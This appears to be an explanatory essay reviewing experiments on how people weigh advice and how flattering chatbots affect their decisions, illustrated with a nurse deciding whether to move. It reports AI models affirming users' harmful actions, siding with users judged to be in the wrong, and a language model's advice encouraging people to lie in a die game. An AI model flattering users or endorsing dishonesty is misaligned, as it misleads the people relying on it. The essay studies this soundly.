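Neutral wording helped only moderately in the one direct test. Leung and Urminsky had some people search Google for caffeine's "health benefits and risks" while others used their own words. People's earlier beliefs still strongly predicted their later ones, though the link was about a seventh weaker with the neutral search. Some of that link should remain, because a page of search results shouldn't override everything a person already knew. Yang and colleagues recommend asking neutrally, or asking a model to compare the options without indicating a favourite. They infer this from how easily models yielded to pressure,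 and didn't test it as a remedy.

When Leung and Urminsky prompted people to run a second search, their final beliefs were no less tied to their original ones, though with only 130 participants the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Considering the opposite search worked better. In another experiment, people who searched for the benefits of caffeine and people who searched for its risks ended up 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.87 points among those who had first considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs.

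This suggests that the nurse should ask for the case against moving, but that is a leading question too. A capable assistant can write a persuasive case against almost any plan, so she learns nothing about her own plan just from getting one. The specific objections are useful if she checks them, because whether they are true doesn't depend on how she asked. For example, if the chatbot warns that rents near the hospital have risen, she can look that up.

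An assistant can also give a broad answer to a narrow question. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots and had 793 people ask them how age affects mental abilities. One gave the most relevant answer to each question, while the other covered pros and cons and several points of view. People who used the broader chatbot became more positive about ageing than those who used the other, and found its answers just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate, but the result suggests that people who ask narrow questions will accept broader answers.

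Judging by Jain and colleagues' results, starting without stored memories should help with some models, but it won't make a lenient model strict. Even without background, GPT-4.1 Mini found no fault with the writer in 73% of its replies. None of these changes would add the night shifts to the conversation, so the nurse has to mention them herself, which is hardest when she would rather not think about them.

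## Do people give more weight to advice they wanted to hear?

Suppose the nurse does mention the night shifts, and the chatbot says that living near her sister would be good for her but night work might wear her down. The confirmation view predicts that she will give more weight to the welcome part, even if both parts are equally well founded.

This prediction is hard to test because the unwelcome part also contradicts what she believes. People have some reason to doubt advice that contradicts their beliefs, whether or not they like it. Estimation experiments show how much people doubt such advice when they have an initial leaning but no preferred answer.

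### Advice far from the first answer

In one experiment, Yaniv had 48 students date historical events, then showed them advice that was near their first answer, far from it, or in between. A computer picked the advice from 120 estimates of the same date by other people. Near advice was 24 years from the student's answer on average, and far advice was 94 years away.

Better-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. Less-informed students gave near advice 0.44 and far advice 0.49. Yaniv suggests that people who know a subject blame the advisor for a large disagreement, while people who don't know it blame themselves. But in his experiment with computer-generated advice, the weight fell with distance in both groups, from 0.31 to 0.23 among the better informed and from 0.38 to 0.30 among the less informed.

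Distant advice can move people further, although they give it less weight. Even the better-informed students probably moved by more years when the advice was further away, since a third of 24 years is 8 years and 17% of 94 years is 16.

People responded to the direction of the advice as well as its distance. Half of the computer-generated advice pointed towards the correct date and half away from it. Better-informed students gave far advice a weight of 0.27 if it pointed the right way and 0.18 if it pointed the wrong way. The distances were the same, so the students were probably comparing the advice with other things they remembered about the event.

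### When it makes sense to discount distant advice

The distance between an advisor's answer and a judge's own can be a clue to the advisor's quality. Suppose a judge is estimating a date and can't tell whether her advisor is careful or guessing. Four in five advisors are careful and typically miss by 20 years, while the rest guess and typically miss by 100. If she knows the subject well, a careful advisor should land near her answer, so advice a century away probably came from someone guessing. If she hardly knows the subject, even a careful advisor will often be far from her answer, so distance is a weaker clue.

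The table shows the best weights if errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Judge's typical error | Best weight for advice 25 years away | Best weight for advice 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 80 years | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A well-informed judge should therefore almost ignore very distant advice, while a poorly informed one should follow most of it. In Yaniv's experiment with real advice, the better-informed students also gave distant advice less weight than the others did, although the students gave most advice too little weight. But this reasoning works only if the judge knows how well informed she is. If a poorly informed judge thinks she is well informed, she will give distant advice a weight of 0.06 when she should give it 0.83.

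The nurse may know her own finances well enough to dismiss a chatbot's claim that she can't afford any flat in the city. But she has never worked nights at the new hospital, so she has much less reason to dismiss advice from a colleague who has.

### Keeping the opinions nearest one's own

People who consult several advisors can also choose whose advice to use. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave 170 students two, four or eight other people's estimates of historical dates. The students kept their own first estimate in about 39% of cases, although it was exactly right less than 5% of the time.

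Yaniv and Milyavsky then looked for a simple rule that would predict people's final answers. With four or eight advisors, the best-fitting rule was to drop the one or two opinions furthest from one's own and average the rest. With eight advisors, however, this rule did not fit significantly better than ignoring all the advice.

Dropping extreme opinions can improve accuracy, because a few people are usually far off. If one advisor in ten is far off, a group of four will include at least one of them about a third of the time. But the opinions to drop are those furthest from the group, which may include the opinion of the person taking the advice.

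Say the nurse guesses that a flat near the new hospital costs 900 a month, and four people who live there say 1,200, 1,250, 1,300 and 1,350. If she drops the two answers furthest from hers and averages the other two with her own guess, she gets about 1,117. If she drops the highest and lowest of all five figures, she discards her own guess and gets an average of 1,250. In the experiment, when there were four or eight advisors, dropping the opinions furthest from the group gave more accurate answers than the students' own revisions. The advice still reduced the students' errors by 27% to 33%.

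In a second experiment, 75 people each received two opinions on every question, one near their own first answer and one far from it. The best single predictor of the final answer was the person's own first answer for 53 people, the near opinion for 21, and the far opinion for one.

Yaniv and Milyavsky explain this pattern the same way Yaniv explained why people discount advice. A person's own reasons fit advice close to their opinion better than advice far from it, so the closer advice seems more likely to be right. But Yaniv and Milyavsky don't rule out that some people also wanted to stay consistent.

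### How near advice raises confidence

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people give very little weight to the advice closest to their own estimate. If people simply trusted advice more the closer it was, they would give this advice the most weight. In the first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals, then saw estimates that supposedly came from an advisor who had ranked seventh out of a hundred. A computer had actually generated these estimates by changing each student's own answer by between 5% and 75%.

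When the advice was only 5% away from their first answer, students kept that answer about 80% of the time. The weight they gave the advice rose steeply as it got further from their answer, then declined slowly. But the further away the advice was, the more kilometres they changed their answer by. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, produced the same pattern. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also found a curved relation between the distance of advice and the weight people gave it.

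Students didn't move towards the near advice, but it made them more confident. In the first experiment, this gain in confidence shrank as the distance grew and disappeared once the advice was 35% to 40% away. A weight of zero can therefore mean either that someone ignored the advice or that they took it as confirmation.

This extra confidence was unfounded because the computer had calculated the advice from the students' own answers. The students had no way of knowing this.

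### Dislike or doubt

The nurse might give her colleague's advice little weight because she dislikes what the colleague says, or because she sincerely thinks the colleague is a poor judge. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, separated these explanations by varying the bonus for an accurate answer. A large enough bonus should lead people who merely dislike the source to give it more weight, but not people who sincerely doubt it.

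In one study, 3,206 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, rated the accuracy of a news headline on a seven-point scale. The headlines were not about politics. One reported a cardiologist's warning about the keto diet. Participants then saw a rating from someone who had voted for either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and rated the headline again. Some could earn up to one cent for this second rating, and others up to $10. The rating they saw always matched the average of three professional fact-checkers, so adopting it exactly would have earned the most money.

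Democrats moved less towards an advisor's rating if the advisor was a Republican, while Republicans treated both kinds of advisor alike. Zhang and Rand had expected the larger bonus to reduce the Democrats' bias, but it made no detectable difference.

The Democrats also said they thought Democrats were better at judging headlines, and a $10 bonus for getting this right didn't change their answers. In fact, the two groups' average errors were practically identical. But participants who heard that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons shifted their beliefs by about 19 percentage points in its favour.

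The results fit better with people sincerely doubting the advice than with their simply disliking it. The $10 bonus may have been too small to matter to people, but it made them follow advice more in general on one measure, which suggests they cared about it. No bonus can show whether people's wishes shaped their beliefs in the first place, and Zhang and Rand acknowledge that their experiment doesn't settle this.

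The study also gave participants no reason to want a headline about diets to be true, so it tested whether they disliked the source rather than the answer. Its practical lesson is that people may discount a source because they don't know its record. If the nurse dismisses her colleague out of sincere doubt, she might listen after learning that the colleague's earlier warnings had been right.

### When advice gives permission

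A clearer test of motive needs people who all want the same answer and who learn nothing about the facts from the advice. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, met both conditions with a game in which 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, which nobody could check. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, so a six was worth £3, although only one participant in ten would receive the money.

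Most participants first read a short piece of advice that encouraged them either to be honest or to report a higher number. Some of the advice came from people, and some from GPT-J, an early language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice. The table shows the results for participants who didn't know whether their advice came from a person or GPT-J, and for those who received no advice.

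| Advice | Average reported roll | Share who reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Be honest, written by AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Report more, written by a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Report more, written by AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| If everyone told the truth | 3.50 | 16.7% |

Advice that encouraged lying increased it, but advice that encouraged honesty had no detectable effect. This difference is better evidence of motive than any result from an estimation task. A student who ignores a suggested date far from their own estimate may think it is wrong, but these participants had just seen the die, so the advice could change only their view of what to do about the roll. Leib and colleagues also assigned the advice at random, so the people who read each kind should have been equally tempted to lie before reading it.

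The asymmetry may be smaller than it looks, because there was more room to increase lying than to reduce it. Honest advice could have lowered the average by at most 0.48, from 3.98 to 3.5, while dishonest advice could have raised it by about 2, to 6. The AI's dishonest advice produced about 30% of the possible increase. Equally effective honest advice would have lowered the average by about 0.15, and the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out an effect of that size. The experiment therefore shows clearly that welcome advice can change what people do, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore unwelcome advice.

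Leib and colleagues suggest that people used the advice as an excuse. In a survey afterwards, people who knew where their advice had come from rated how justifiable it was to lie in the game. Those who had read dishonest advice rated it 41 out of 100, and those who had read honest advice rated it 28. But those who had read dishonest advice also thought more people would lie, rating this at 76 compared with 67. Some may therefore have lied because the advice changed their idea of what was normal, rather than because they wanted an excuse.

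Participants in the die game wanted money and knew they weren't supposed to lie for it. The nurse wouldn't be breaking a similar rule by moving, and she also wants to know whether she would be happy there. The chatbot's encouragement could act as permission if she is hesitating out of guilt towards her present ward. If she is hesitating because she doesn't know how she would cope with night shifts, she needs information, and we can't tell from the die game how she would weigh it.

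### Whether the advisor is a person or an AI

In the die game, AI advice was about as effective as human advice. Telling people the source of their advice made no difference, and those who weren't told guessed it correctly 49.9% of the time. Participants kept most of the responsibility for what they reported, and gave an AI advisor about as much of it as they gave a human one.

Earlier research suggested that people's reliance on AI advice would depend on the task. According to Leib and colleagues, studies such as those by Logg and colleagues (2019) and Castelo and colleagues (2019) showed that people readily rely on algorithms for numerical estimates and other technical questions, but other work found them reluctant to use AI for subjective decisions, especially ethical ones. GPT-J's effect on honesty doesn't fit with that reluctance. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the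 Age of Personal AI* doesn't support a general preference for human or AI advisors, because their ranking depended on how the researchers calculated the weight people gave each advisor.

The AI's recommendation seems to matter more than how human the AI sounds. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of patients and chose the most likely of three diagnoses. A recorded voice, supposedly an AI's, then agreed with their choice half the time and recommended another diagnosis the other half. The voice was warm and human-like in some cases and flat and machine-like in others. Participants trusted the human-like voice more, but there was no detectable difference in how the two voices affected their choices or confidence.

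| | AI agreed | AI recommended another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence (seven-point scale) | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but the first row doesn't support that, because people have no reason to change a diagnosis when the AI agrees with it. When it disagreed, they switched nearly half the time, about as often as we would expect if they trusted the AI as much as themselves. They also took longer over unwelcome advice, so they don't seem to have ignored it.

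Agreement from the AI raised people's confidence a lot, while disagreement hardly lowered it. This is the main argument for bias, but unbiased reasoning can produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman gives her diagnosis a 50% chance of being right and each of two alternatives 25%, and the AI names the correct diagnosis 60% of the time and each wrong one 20%. If the AI agrees with her, her diagnosis becomes 75% likely. If it names an alternative, that one becomes 50% likely and hers falls to 33%. She should then switch to the AI's diagnosis, with the same 50% confidence she originally had in her own.

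People who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed are more informative. They lost only 0.36 points of confidence, much less than people gained when the AI agreed. Someone who is 70% sure and trusts the AI should gain about 18 percentage points of confidence if it agrees and lose about 16 if it disagrees. The gains and losses in the experiment were less even, which could be a sign of bias. But the people who kept their diagnosis were probably those who trusted the AI least, so they had less reason to lose confidence when it disagreed.

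These were written cases, so participants had no reason to hope for one diagnosis over another. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues note that people with symptoms of their own might hold more firmly to an answer they hoped for or feared, or might trust their own sense of their body over the AI.

### Professionals and their first judgements

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw an AI's recommendation about how to direct the patient's care. Participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, if it fitted their diagnosis.

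Clinicians who accept AI advice more often when it matches their own diagnosis don't necessarily do so because they want to be right. A trained clinician's diagnosis is evidence about the patient, so an AI that contradicts it is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees. Higher acceptance of matching advice is also partly automatic, because a clinician can accept it without changing her decision. To show that she was protecting her own judgement, researchers would have to find that she gave contrary advice less weight than its accuracy warranted.

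Agreement can do harm even when the professional has no such motive. In another study that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe, pathologists estimated what percentage of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Time pressure weakened this effect, although one might expect hurried people to accept agreement more readily.

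### Agreement and advice in general

Agreement seems to affect confidence more reliably than disagreement does. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which people bet on their own judgement and could change the bet after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised their bets more than disagreement lowered them, and they considered how strongly a partner agreed but not how strongly a partner disagreed. In another study, people became surer of their answer when AI advice agreed with it.

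Simply receiving AI advice has a much less certain effect. In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned events such as a dinner party or a staff retreat. About half received GPT-4's suggestions, and the rest worked alone. Participants rated their confidence before and after writing each plan.

The advice made people more confident in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also made them more confident in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for self-confidence before the task, average self-confidence afterward did not differ between people with and without advice. The advice only weakened the link between self-confidence before and after the task (p = 0.042), which suggests that it raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and slightly lowered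 that of people who started out sure. The difference didn't carry over to the next event they planned alone.

Participants hadn't written a plan before they saw the AI's, so the AI's plan couldn't match one of their own. That may be why their confidence rose much less consistently than in the experiments where an advisor repeated someone's own estimate or diagnosis.

The advice did affect what they wrote. People who received it covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people who worked alone. But the researchers had removed three important steps from the AI's suggestions, and people who received the advice included only 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. None of them had a reason to want those steps left out. Similarly, even if the nurse had no wish to move, she might have forgotten to check housing costs if the chatbot hadn't mentioned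 them.

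## What an agreeable assistant does to decisions

A chatbot that reminds the nurse to check housing costs may help her even if it also flatters her. Results differ across experiments on which effect is larger. In some, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. In others, a sycophantic chatbot made no clear difference to people's choices, or even made them less one-sided.

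### Quarrels and apologies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known evidence of harm. The researchers first compared how often 11 AI models and people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly took a side. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more". This probably means 48 percentage points more, or about 87%, because the paper's chart shows the figure as a difference from the human rate. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

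Another comparison used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the community had decided against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A second group of people would probably have sided with some of the writers, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people.

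The models rarely told users outright that they were right, according to Stanford (2026). One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. Such neutral, academic language may be one reason people didn't notice the flattery.

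Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to disapprove. The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

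The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after agreeable replies than after critical ones.

| Dispute | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with warm or machine-like replies | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with replies labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about them and had already formed a view. Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. Writing such a letter is more like apologising than giving a rating is, but it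 is much easier than apologising in person.

A warm tone made no clear difference to these judgements, and neither did labelling the reply as written by a person or an AI. People rated a reply more highly if they thought a person had written it, but they were influenced just as much if they thought an AI had. Agreeable replies had a larger effect on people who saw the advisor as objective, and participants often called the agreeable chatbot "fair" or "honest".

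People also preferred the agreeable advisor. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of consulting it again about 13% higher.

None of this shows how much of the difference came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply, and they note that people often read neutral replies as approval. The agreeable replies may have made people surer of themselves, or the critical ones may have made them doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

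### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants and included a group whose chatbot took no position. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate participants' views and another to question them, and gave a third no instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

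*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable版 chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. People also became about 4 points more certain after talking to the agreeable chatbot. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation. The chatbot without instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

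The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third tested whether people were responding to one-sided facts or to validation. When chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one. There was no such difference when chatbots validated or challenged people without giving facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

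Rathje and colleagues also found that agreeable chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones, which they saw as highly biased, while they saw the agreeable ones as unbiased. The researchers had told both kinds of chatbot to take a side, so people seem to have noticed bias mainly when it went against their own views.

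### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

If an agreeable chatbot pushes people towards what they already favour, people who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 Americans, who each made ten of 30 kinds of decision. In one, people divided $3 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they split money between a savings account and a stock fund, and received the proceeds a year later. Others involved estimating a tax bill or choosing how much dull work to do at 25 cents a task. In 24 of the 30 kinds, money depended on what the participant decided.

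Participants read about each decision and said which of two directions they were leaning in. They then did one of three things before making their final choice:

- They went straight to the choice without a chat.
- They talked for up to four minutes to a default chatbot, designed to behave like ChatGPT.
- They talked to a more sycophantic version, which had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

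Each participant went through all three conditions several times. Each chat opened with an editable, prewritten message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning.

The default chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. The more sycophantic version raised this to 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect on decisions by comparing the average choices of people who leaned towards a higher number, such as giving more, with those of people who leaned towards a lower one. They expressed the gap in standard deviations so that they could combine choices measured in dollars, hours and percentages.

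| Condition | Gap between opposite-leaning groups | Change from no chat |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | |
| Default chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 (could be chance) |

The default chatbot reduced the gap by about a fifth, and the two groups moved towards each other by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee, showed much sign of a larger gap, and one such result among 30 could easily be chance.

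When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, about 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by as much as it did. But the experts had just answered a question about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have made them think of harm.

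Three of the tasks probably exaggerate the result. Each had only two options, so someone leaning towards yes could switch only to no, and even random switches would bring the two groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these three choices with people's certainty that a given option was best, the overall reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Random switches can't explain the whole result, though, because the default chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

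On the other tasks, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. A generous person and a selfish one may both know how they want to divide $3, and a chatbot that moves both towards the middle doesn't obviously help either of them. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but advice that agrees with people tends to raise their confidence even when it is worthless, as it did when a computer derived advice from people's own estimates.

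The gap shrank more in conversations where the chatbot gave more facts or a larger share of opposing considerations. The share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of this change than the chatbot's flattery or general agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery made people more willing to accept criticism.

### Which chatbot people wanted, and for what

After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. Participants knew that for one in a hundred of them, the researchers would act on one of these answers. About 65% wanted the same one. Demand for the more sycophantic version was 1.5 percentage points lower, which could be chance, and on five-point scales people rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They more clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o,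 for which demand was 5.6 percentage points lower.

The default chatbot already flattered people, so these results suggest that they don't want much more flattery, not that they dislike it.

Before most decisions, participants said whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about this task or a later one. They were more likely to want help with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral decisions. The gap shrank at least as much on tasks where they wanted help as on the others, so people seem to have been looking for information more than for support. But participants chose only which task to use a chatbot for, so we can't tell from their answers when people would rather have no advice.

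Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. Models had not become more sycophantic since 2024. The default chatbot therefore seems to represent ordinary chatbots fairly well, at least in their first replies to questions like these.

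### A donation to charity

Maier and colleagues told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. In chats before the decision, 87% of AI advisors explicitly or implicitly affirmed the participant's plan, compared with 47% of human advisors. Hardly any advisor of either kind openly challenged the plan.

People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. Its results are compatible with AI advice doing anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit no effect and some effect. These favoured no effect by only 2.4 to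 1 when AI advice was compared with no advice, and by 5.2 to 1 when it was compared with human advice.

The average could also hide the expected effect of an agreeable advisor, because it might stay the same if the advisor encouraged generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less. Researchers would need to know what everyone first intended to give to check this, but the group without advice did not report their intentions.

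Donations may have been so similar because advisors suggested similar amounts. When they named a figure, AI advisors suggested £36.70 on average and human advisors £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues asked the same AI model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. They conclude that it adapted to the people it advised. Sycophancy may therefore have made the AI less influential here, because a model that gave everyone that same answer would have told them to donate all the money.

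### Reddit as a standard for human advice

The chats are also relevant to a dispute about how much more agreeable AI models are than people. Maier and colleagues object that the human advice in the *Science* study came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar objection in a letter to the journal, arguing that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they are also likely to flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

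Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human standard is perfect, because people use AI as an advisor, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their standard because users often expect AI to be neutral. They got similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

Maier and colleagues' own figures largely resolve the objection. Their human advisors were strangers talking privately to one person, with no Reddit audience, and the AI was still 40 percentage points more likely than they were to affirm that person's plan. Friends might be more agreeable than strangers, but nobody in this dispute measured that. Even if friends flatter people as much as AI does, the flattery could still do harm.

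### A debate with three kinds of chatbot

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot, based on the older GPT-3.5, always agreed with the student, always disagreed, or gave one argument for each side.

| Chatbot | Changed their position | Trust in the chatbot (seven-point scale) |
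|---|---|---|
| Always disagreed | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Always agreed | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 |
| Balanced | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 |

Students changed their position more often after talking to the opposing chatbot than the balanced one. The difference between the opposing and agreeable chatbots is borderline (p is about 0.06, calculated from the counts), and the paper calls it significant in one place and not significant in another.

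In a study by Song and colleagues, a third of students changed their position even though the chatbot agreed with everything they said. A move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, so some students would probably have changed their answer anyway. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many.

Students trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the agreeable one. This suggests that a chatbot can present objections without losing people's trust, as long as it doesn't oppose everything they say.

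The students then discussed the subject with a member of the research team, who posed as an ordinary participant and disagreed with them. Students who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their replies, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing one. This does not fit well with the idea that agreeable chatbots make people less conciliatory. But the analysis treated about six replies from each student as if they came from different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

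### Why the results differ

The studies compared agreeable chatbots with different alternatives, and they measured different things.

| Subject | Compared with | What people reported or did | Result for the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal conflict | A critical chatbot | Beliefs and intentions | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| A political issue | A chat about pets | Attitudes | Slightly more extreme and more certain |
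| Thirty decisions | No chat | Mostly choices involving money | Opposite sides closer together with the default version, no clear change with the more sycophantic one |
| A donation | A human advisor or no advice | A choice involving money | No clear change in the average |
| Growth and the environment | A balanced or an opposing chatbot | A stated position | About as many changes as with the balanced chatbot |

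The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement between the findings. The study of personal conflicts shows that people feel differently after approval than after criticism. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, it doesn't show how people would have felt without a chatbot. Someone could become less one-sided after talking to an ordinary chatbot and still be more one-sided than if she had talked to a critical one.

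The measured effect of an agreeable chatbot depends on what it is compared with. In Rathje and colleagues' results, the agreeable chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 points compared with a chat about pets, and by almost 5 points compared with the disagreeable chatbot. If the effects in the live chats about personal conflicts split in the same proportion, which nobody has tested, the agreeable chatbot would account for a little over half of the 1.04-point increase in people's belief that they were right.

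How much people seem to want agreement also depends on the alternative. They preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that criticised or challenged them. But they did not prefer an extra-agreeable chatbot to an ordinary one, which was already agreeable, and Naveed and Fain found the same.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot narrowed the gap less when it was more one-sided. The gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations when 62% of the chatbot's considerations supported the user, and by 0.18 less than that when 77% did. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of considerations on each side would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations, and one with about 80% supporting the user wouldn't have narrowed it at all. This is only a rough estimate because the experiment had no balanced chatbot, but it suggests that ordinary sycophancy may have reduced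 the benefit by about two-fifths, even though people did better with the chatbot than without it.

The agreeable chatbot in the study of personal conflicts endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, so the study can't be dismissed as a test of unusually strong flattery. But a typical model may be more one-sided about a quarrel than about a tax bill. It also has less to offer in a quarrel, because it has only the user's account, whereas a flattering chatbot can still do the arithmetic on a tax bill. The most useful thing it could add to a quarrel is the other person's point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention it.

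Many people have already heard the main arguments about gun control or abortion, so a chatbot may have little new information to pull them towards the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in subjects tied to people's identities. They found no clear difference between moral and other decisions in their own experiment, but most of their moral tasks involved dividing or spending modest sums under clear rules, and none was about whether the participant had treated a friend badly.

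It is less clear whether flattery changes attitudes more than it changes paid choices. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices moved closer together, but their confidence that their original leaning was right showed no clear change. The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of that convergence, so flattery did affect choices. Nobody has yet counted real apologies after these chats, or tested attitudes and paid choices on the same political subject, so it is hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of what was measured.

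The studies do agree that the content of the advice matters more than its tone. Warmth made no clear difference in the personal conflicts, and one-sided facts accounted for the change in political attitudes. Batista and Griffiths found that selected examples could make people overconfident even without praise. A chatbot that congratulates the nurse and then lists the drawbacks of moving may therefore do less harm than one that soberly lists only the benefits.

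### How real requests differ from these experiments

Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a ready-made message that included which way they were leaning. This made the test harder, because the chatbot had the information it needed to flatter each participant, yet it still brought people closer together. The message also made the test easier, because it described the decision accurately and participants would have had to edit it to leave out an inconvenient fact. The nurse writes her own message and can leave out the night shifts. People in the live chats about personal conflicts also told the story themselves, which is closer to how people normally ask for advice.

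Participants also formed their leanings within minutes of reading about an unfamiliar task, and on many tasks they had no reason to want one answer to be correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence about initial leanings than about preferred answers. The task of dividing $3 comes closer to testing preferred answers, because people may want permission to keep the money, but they had only a few dollars at stake. The nurse, by contrast, has long wanted to live near her sister, and moving would change her life.

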